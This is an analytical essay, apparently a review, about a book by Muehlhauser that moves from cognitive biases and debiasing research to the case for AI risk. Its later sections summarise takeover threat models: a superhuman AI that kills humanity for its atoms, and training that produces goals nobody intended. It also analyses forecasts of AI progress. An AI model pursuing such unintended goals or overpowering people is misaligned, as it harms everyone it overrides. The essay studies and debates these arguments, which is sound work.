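Anchoring has held up better. The wheel in the 1974 experiment was rigged to stop at 10 or 65. Each student first judged whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African was higher or lower than that number, then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% after a 10 and 45% after a 65. Muehlhauser omits the higher-or-lower question, which matters because it makes people consider the number as a possible answer. *Cognitive Biases*, a preregistered experiment with 1,236 students in Nairobi, tested whether high stakes reduce anchoring and three other errors. Students who stood to win more than a month's income spent longer on the problems, but their answers improved only slightly or not at all.

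Muehlhauser attributes the effect to priming, and quotes a claim that "any random thing that happens to you can hijack your judgment" and personality for a few minutes. That claim reflects a different line of research, in which a passing word or image was supposed to change unrelated behaviour. In the most famous example, from 1996, students walked away more slowly after unscrambling sentences that contained words about old age. A few weeks after Muehlhauser posted the chapter, Stéphane Doyen and colleagues published a replication that used automatic timing and found no slowing. In 2014 the Many Labs project repeated 13 effects with 36 groups of participants. Anchoring was among the strongest, while glimpses of a flag or of money had no detectable influence on people's political and economic views. An irrelevant number can therefore shift an estimate, but there is little reason to think that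 any random event can change a personality.

The sophistication effect has held up worst in later studies. Charles Taber and Milton Lodge (2006) had students evaluate arguments about gun control and affirmative action. Although told to be even-handed, the students rated arguments for their own side as stronger and worked harder to refute the others. Both tendencies were clearest among students who knew the most about politics or held the strongest views. Later work by Dan Kahan and colleagues seemed to extend the finding to people who are good with numbers. But Michael Stagnaro, Ben Tappin and David Rand (2023) found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large, nationally representative US sample.

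Stanovich's own research also counts against Muehlhauser's claim that clever people are more one-sided than others. He and Richard West told American students about a German car that was eight times as likely as a typical family car to kill the occupants of another vehicle in a crash. About 78% thought that the United States should ban it. When the car was a Ford and the question was whether Germany should ban it, about 51% said yes. In 2013 Stanovich, West and Maggie Toplak reviewed many experiments of this kind and concluded that such one-sidedness has very little relation to intelligence. Knowledge does help on other problems, as it did when graduates who had studied statistics rated the descriptions of Linda.

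### What training changes

"Consider the opposite" has good experimental support. In 1984 Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston gave students with firm views on the death penalty two studies to read, one suggesting that it deters murder and one suggesting that it does not. The students thought the study that supported their view was better. Telling students to be as objective as possible made no difference. Other students had to ask themselves whether they would have judged each study the same way if its results had been the opposite, and their bias disappeared. Asher Koriat, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff reported in 1980 that people became less overconfident when they wrote down reasons why their answers might be wrong. In 2000 Thomas Mussweiler and colleagues found that car experts who named arguments against a suggested price relied on it less.

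In all three experiments, however, the researchers told people when to use the technique, a reminder they wouldn't get at work. Sellier et al. (2019), in *Debiasing Training Transfers to the Field*, tested whether training helps without one. They gave 290 graduate students a single session, built around a computer game, on the tendency to look only for confirming evidence. Depending on their timetables, students had the session before or after they worked on a business case modelled on the launch of the space shuttle *Challenger*. Nobody told them that the case was related to the training. Students trained beforehand were 29% less likely to choose the inferior solution that the obvious evidence seemed to confirm.

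Muehlhauser cites Geoffrey Fong, David Krantz and Richard Nisbett (1986) for the claim that cognitive override requires earlier training. The three researchers taught people the law of large numbers, which says that large samples are a better guide than small ones, and found that a short lesson led people to apply it to everyday problems. In one experiment, they telephoned men taking an introductory statistics course and presented the call as a survey about sports. One question was why baseball's best newcomer usually does less well in his second year. A good statistical answer is that an outstanding season usually depends partly on luck, which is unlikely to be as good the next year. The share of men who gave this kind of answer rose from 16% at the start of the term to 37% at the end. For a similar question about early-season batting averages, it rose from 50% to 70%. The course helped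 the men reason statistically outside the classroom, though most still didn't do so when asked about the newcomer.

The bat-and-ball problem takes less mathematics. The algebra that gives a price of five cents for the ball solves any problem of the same form. For example, a racket and a shuttlecock that cost $5.40 together and differ by $5.00 cost $5.20 and $0.20. Kahneman, in *A Perspective on Judgment and Choice*, reports that about half of the students tested at Princeton and Michigan got the original problem wrong. *The Bat and Ball Problem Revisited* quotes his and Shane Frederick's explanation that $1.10 splits naturally into a dollar and ten cents, and that ten cents is about the right size.

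Cognitive override begins with noticing that an intuition needs checking, yet warnings help surprisingly little. In *You're wrong!*, Janssen, Raoelison and de Neys (2020) gave people 15 versions of the bat-and-ball problem and, for the middle five, told half the participants whether each answer was right. This feedback had no significant effect on average, although a few people improved. Andrew Meyer and Shane Frederick (2023) ran 59 studies with 72,310 participants and found that many people kept their first answer even when simple arithmetic in front of them contradicted it.

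Explaining the solution works much better. In *Examining the role of deliberation in de-bias training* (2024), people improved most when they could think about the explanation freely, but they still improved when they had to follow it under severe time pressure while handling a second task. The gain persisted over two months. In *Adieu Bias*, Franiatte, Boissin and colleagues trained 147 French speakers on this problem, the Linda type and a third kind. Many then gave the right answer before they had time to deliberate, so the training had improved their intuitions.

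*Critical Thinking Classes Can Reduce Common Biases* (Bishop, Feltz and Conway, 2026) has the longest follow-up. It compared 113 students in a one-semester critical thinking course with 284 in other philosophy courses. The teacher introduced each rule with an easy case that students already got right, then had them practice recognizing it in harder cases for the rest of the semester. One rule was to ignore sunk costs, meaning money or effort that nobody can recover. Students rated, from 1 to 7, how good a reason such a cost gave for carrying on. The trained group's average fell from 5.4 to 1.4, while the others stayed at about 5.5. The course also reduced three other errors, including inferring cause from correlation. It made no clear difference to the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a run of bad luck makes good luck due, but few students had committed it before the course. The trained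 students' ratings of two sound arguments barely changed, so they had not simply become harder to convince.

Sixteen months later, trained students still did better on new problems about all four errors, though some of the gain had faded. On correlation and cause, where a lower score is better, their average had risen from 2.3 to 3.4, compared with 5.0 for the other students. Only 28 trained students took this test, and they had chosen to take the course. The new problems also had the same format as the old ones, which may have reminded students of the class. None of the four errors is on Muehlhauser's list, but the result is good evidence that people can learn to avoid specific mistakes and remember how for more than a year.

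### How crazy, and how curable

People make systematic errors, and some persist despite expertise and large rewards, but "crazy" overstates the case. Tversky and Kahneman deny that their focus on error implies that people are inept, and they point out that they designed their problems to produce mistakes. The 85% error rate on the Linda problem therefore does not measure how often people reason badly in daily life. Rewording the question to ask "how many" can also remove most of the error, which would be hard to explain if people had no grasp of the conjunction rule.

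The evidence is divided on whether a rational self lies beneath the shortcuts. Tversky and Kahneman reject the statistician Dennis Lindley's hope that inside every incoherent person "there is a coherent one trying to get out". They found that 65% of students preferred a bad argument about Linda to a valid one, even when shown both. But 76% accepted the valid argument when it concerned the die, and Bishop's students readily endorsed each rule in an easy case. People seem to have many of the right rules already but fail to notice when to use them. This view is less flattering than Lindley's but more hopeful than Muehlhauser's claim that a person just is heuristics and biases.

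It also explains why training can work quickly. The bat-and-ball explanations are short, and a one-semester American college course usually has about 45 hours of class. These experiments support teaching particular rules with plenty of varied practice. No one in them trained for thousands of hours, so they don't show whether the later hours would add much, or whether someone who has learned a hundred such rules would reason well about a problem that none of those rules covers.

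## What the chapter adds to the book's case about AI

Muehlhauser mentions machine intelligence only in the last sentence of *The Crazy Robot's Rebellion*, where he hopes trained people may be able to navigate an intelligence explosion. The chapter adds to his case about AI by giving readers a reason to distrust their first reaction to the ten chapters that follow.

### From rationality to AI

Muehlhauser explains twice why a book about AI begins with rationality. In *The Laws of Thought* he writes that he can't get far discussing AI with someone who rejects logic, probability theory or decision theory. He says such a person will end up arguing that human intelligence runs on magic, that machines become kinder as they become cleverer, or that it is simple to specify what humans want. But someone could accept all of Muehlhauser's rules and still believe that cleverer machines will be kinder,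 because that is a claim about machines and breaks no law of probability.

His better explanation is in *Not Built to Think About AI*, the chapter after the one on robots. It opens with the *Terminator* films, in which an AI sends killer robots after the last human survivors. Muehlhauser thinks a real superhuman AI would leave no survivors. Whatever its goal, even one as dull as maximizing oil production, people might resist it, and their atoms would be useful for something else, so the AI would kill everyone as quickly as it could. Films rarely show this because a sudden and total defeat makes a poor story.

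The chapter then returns to the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. In a 1978 study by Sarah Lichtenstein and colleagues, participants thought accidents killed about as many people as disease and that homicide was more common than suicide. Disease actually killed sixteen times as many, and suicide was twice as common as homicide. Muehlhauser points out that every superhuman AI his readers have encountered is fictional, so they will judge a prediction about AI by how well it matches the films they remember. He says this is why he began with rationality.

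He adds several other biases from his earlier list. Readers who know that *The Terminator* is irrelevant will still start from it and adjust too little. They admire intelligence, so they may expect an intelligent machine to be benevolent. They also feel no more motivated to prevent 100,000 deaths than to prevent 100.

Muehlhauser returns to the reader's state of mind in the tenth chapter, *Don't Flinch Away*, just before he discusses what superhuman AI would mean for people. His example is Hiroo Onoda, a Japanese lieutenant who stayed in the jungle of a Philippine island until 1974 because he found something suspicious in every report that the war was over. Muehlhauser thinks everyone avoids unwelcome conclusions in milder ways, and he offers two remedies. One is to leave a "line of retreat" by picturing how one would live if a frightening idea were true, and only then weighing the evidence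 for it. The other is to name the evasion as it happens. For example, when he catches himself recalling that sugar isn't so bad, he adds that he may think so only because he wants a cookie.

A line of retreat works by making a belief less uncomfortable, but one may be hard to find in the case of AI. Someone who imagines believing that AI threatens everyone may conclude that she would have to give up most of her other plans. Muehlhauser, for example, quit his job in Los Angeles and moved to Berkeley.

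### Yudkowsky on bias and catastrophe

In the chapter, Muehlhauser remarks that things get scary when one considers how biases affect people's response to existential risks, which are threats to humanity's survival. He links the remark to Yudkowsky's (2006) *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks*, which anticipates much of *Not Built to Think About AI*. Yudkowsky argues that anyone who estimates such risks needs to know the research on bias as well as the relevant physics or biology.

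Yudkowsky expects people to underestimate the chance of human extinction because nobody has lived through one. He compares them to people who live on flood plains and treat the worst flood they remember as the worst that can happen. Dams and levees prevent small floods, so people take fewer precautions, and the rare large flood then does enough damage to raise the yearly average.

People also tend to overestimate the chance that many things will all happen and to underestimate the chance that at least one of many things will. Yudkowsky's example has seven events, and if they are independent the figures are easy to work out:

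P(all seven happen, at 90% each) = 0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48

P(at least one of seven happens, at 10% each) = 1 − 0.9⁷ ≈ 0.52

Seven near-certainties are slightly less likely than not to all happen, while at least one of seven long shots probably will. Yudkowsky argues that extinction in the next century is like the long shots, because any one of several disasters could cause it. A detailed reassurance is like the near-certainties, because if humanity's safety depends on A, B, C, D and E all holding, the failure of any one could be fatal.

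Yudkowsky ends with a warning that Muehlhauser's readers could use. Any true but uncomfortable idea will look like the product of some bias, so he advises showing that an opponent has the facts wrong before blaming bias. For example, people can learn how often asteroids hit the Earth only from astronomy and the historical record, not from a critic who calls a novel about an asteroid strike apocalyptic and naive.

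### How far the argument reaches

Across these chapters, Muehlhauser in effect argues that human intuition errs in systematic ways and should be especially unreliable about superhuman AI, which nobody has encountered. By this reasoning, a reader who finds the idea of an AI catastrophe absurd should set that feeling aside and judge the case by the laws of thought.

The claim about AI plausibly holds even for people whose intuitions are otherwise excellent. *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, an online companion to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), reports that in 1989 the chess champion Garry Kasparov called the idea of a computer becoming world champion ridiculous. He lost a match to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997. Kasparov's intuitions about chess came from long practice against people, which had taught him little about how machines would improve.

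The argument removes a reason for dismissing the danger, but it doesn't supply a reason for believing in it. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of new information, makes this clear:

odds of danger after = odds before × P(feels absurd | danger) / P(feels absurd | no danger)

Suppose 90% of people would find an AI catastrophe absurd whether or not the danger were real. The fraction is then 90/90, or 1, so the feeling of absurdity is not evidence either way. Someone who began with a 10% probability that the danger is real should stay at 10%.

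Other chapters give the reasons for raising that figure. In *Superstition in Retreat*, Muehlhauser argues that AI will match human intelligence if science continues, because intelligence is a matter of processing information and things other than brains can do that. In *Plenty of Room Above Us*, he argues that machines could go further, because accidents of evolution, such as slow neurons and the width of the birth canal, set the human level. In *Intelligence Explosion*, he argues that a machine able to improve its own design could leave people as far behind as people have left chimpanzees.

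In *Value is Complex and Fragile*, Muehlhauser argues that powerful AI is dangerous. He borrows a thought experiment about a device that produces whatever outcome its user requests. A man asks it to get his mother out of a burning building, and the gas main explodes and hurls her body into the air. He had not thought to specify that she should be alive. Muehlhauser concludes that a safe request would have to include everything people value, which nobody knows how to write down. *No God to Save Us* adds that nothing in physics forbids human extinction. None of these arguments relies on the experiment in which people rank descriptions of Linda.

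Human error could still increase the danger more directly, because people who misjudge risks may build a machine they cannot control. Yudkowsky opens his paper with the thought that if anyone destroys the Earth, it will probably be by mistake. The risk of such a mistake is the chapter's strongest link to the book's case about AI, but Muehlhauser only hints at it.

Muehlhauser also doesn't present humans' neglect of their genes' "goal" as a bad sign for AI, though his robot metaphor suggests that warning. In the chapters that argue for the danger, he instead uses evolution to show how much a blind process can build and to explain why people have so many different desires. Yudkowsky and Soares do give the warning in their 2025 book. Natural selection favoured whatever spread genes, yet it produced creatures who use contraception, so a company that trains an AI towards one goal may get a machine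 with a different goal. On this analogy, a robot's rebellion is good for the robot but bad for its maker. An obvious objection is that natural selection does not make AI systems, so evolved creatures are a poor guide to them. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine*, examine a different evolutionary argument, by Dan Hendrycks, that AI systems will themselves undergo natural selection and acquire animal drives such as dominance. The objection is less damaging to Yudkowsky and Soares's argument, which requires only that training can produce goals nobody intended. It still has some force, because developers can test and retrain a system, whereas natural selection had no foresight.

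### Biases on both sides

Most of the biases that Muehlhauser describes could also lead people to exaggerate the danger from AI. He expects readers who have seen *The Terminator* to assume that humans will win at the last minute. But the film also makes it easy to imagine machines attacking people, so the availability heuristic should make an attack seem more likely than it is.

The conjunction rule is a more serious problem for believers. Suppose that a catastrophe requires five things: people build an AI as capable as themselves, it rapidly improves its own design, its goals conflict with theirs, nobody manages to correct or contain it, and it then destroys them. If each step has a probability of 0.8 given the earlier ones, the whole has a probability of

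0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33

A reader who finds every step likely may conclude that the catastrophe is likely too, although her own figures imply it probably won't happen. Muehlhauser warns only about the opposite mistake. He says people will overestimate the chance that X, Y and Z all go right and AI therefore turns out well.

Believers can reply that many routes could lead to the same outcome. With three independent routes of this kind, the chance that at least one leads to catastrophe would be 1 − 0.67³, or about 0.70. But the routes are unlikely to be independent, since all of them require a very capable AI and most require it to have the wrong goals. If every route shared the first three steps above, the total could not exceed 0.8³, or about 0.51, no matter how many routes there were.

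They can also reply that long chains tend to produce underestimates. A sceptic who divided the same story into ten steps and cautiously gave each a probability of 0.8 would get 0.11 overall, although nothing about the world had changed. People also easily forget that each figure should assume the earlier steps have already happened. Once a machine has far outstripped its designers and has goals that conflict with theirs, their failure to contain it is much less surprising than it seemed at the start. And under Muehlhauser's decision theory, an improbable catastrophe can be worth preventing, so a one-in-three chance of extinction, or even one in ten, would justify a great deal of effort.

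Yudkowsky has openly admitted his own mistakes in the believers' direction. He once gave a 90% chance that someone would develop AI between 2005 and 2025, with 2018 as the most likely year, but by 2006 he considered that statement "complete gibberish". *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism* also rejects bad arguments for its own side, such as the idea that AIs will turn on humanity because they resent working without pay, which assumes that a machine would have human emotions.

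### The author's own case

The sophistication effect, if it is real, applies to Muehlhauser as much as to his critics. In *My Own Story* he writes that a paragraph by the mathematician I. J. Good about the intelligence explosion "ran me over like a train". He spent a week looking for counterarguments and then accepted that such an explosion was likely. A week is short compared with the thousands of hours he recommends to others, and he later led an organization devoted to the idea.

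Muehlhauser anticipates the charge of fanaticism. He imagines a critic saying that he grew up believing he was on a mission to save humanity before a super-powerful being arrived, then lost his faith and found a replacement in AI. He considers three answers. First, the charge is only psychologizing and doesn't address the evidence, though he concedes that facts about his psychology help readers judge how far to trust him. Second, he disputes the story. As an evangelical he was committed to such beliefs in theory, but he doesn't recall feeling that Christ's return was imminent. He does admit that he is drawn to epic things, including the rock band Muse and the film *Avatar*. Third, he appeals to the people who trust his judgment: readers of his atheism blog who followed him to Less Wrong, and the staff of the Singularity Institute, who saw how readily he changed his mind.

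Muehlhauser's appeal to other people's trust is weak, because the blog readers who followed him were the ones he had persuaded, and the institute's staff already worked on the dangers of AI. His first answer, that his need for a mission doesn't show he is wrong about AI, is sound, but he should extend it to opponents who wish to avoid a frightening thought. His request that readers be very skeptical of what he says is fair, and it applies to his opponents' claims too.

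### The forecasters' record

Forecasts of AI progress offer a rough test of whose judgment was better. Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) compares 18 months of predictions with what happened. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, were the furthest off, along with the general public. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion by July. AI experts did better but still underestimated the pace of progress. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of them in September 2026, and by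 October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

Todd was more bullish than most, but he predicted that AI would score only 32% on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026. It had reached 94% by September.

Company leaders, by contrast, were slightly too optimistic. *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress, was also too fast. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as in their scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. Most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment.

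The record supports Muehlhauser's suspicion that people would underestimate AI. It gives less support to his remedy, since superforecasters, who are unusually good at reasoning about probabilities, did no better than AI experts who may have lacked that skill. Todd traces his own errors to gaps in his knowledge. He was unsure whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would continue, and he had not realized that a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark can be as large a step as one from 10% to 20%. His forecasts improved after he corrected both mistakes.

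This evidence is observational, however, and there isn't much of it. Nobody assigned people to training at random, and superforecasters differ from AI researchers in many ways besides their skill with probabilities. The predictions were also closely related, so a single surprise about the pace of progress could have made most of them wrong. Superforecasters might have done even worse without their skills. Yudkowsky reports that training did help people judge their own uncertainty in a better-controlled setting. Participants gave ranges that they were 98% sure contained the right answer, so only 2% of answers should have fallen outside them. After feedback and a long explanation, that share fell from 34% to 19%.

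The forecasts also concern how fast AI would advance, not whether it would be dangerous. Someone could have predicted every benchmark score correctly without knowing what a superhuman machine would do.

In *The AI Problem, with Solutions*, Muehlhauser lists the effect of widespread rationality training on AI risk among the questions that still need research. He thinks people can probably reduce the risk by donating to AI safety organizations and persuading others to take it seriously, and neither requires thousands of hours of study.
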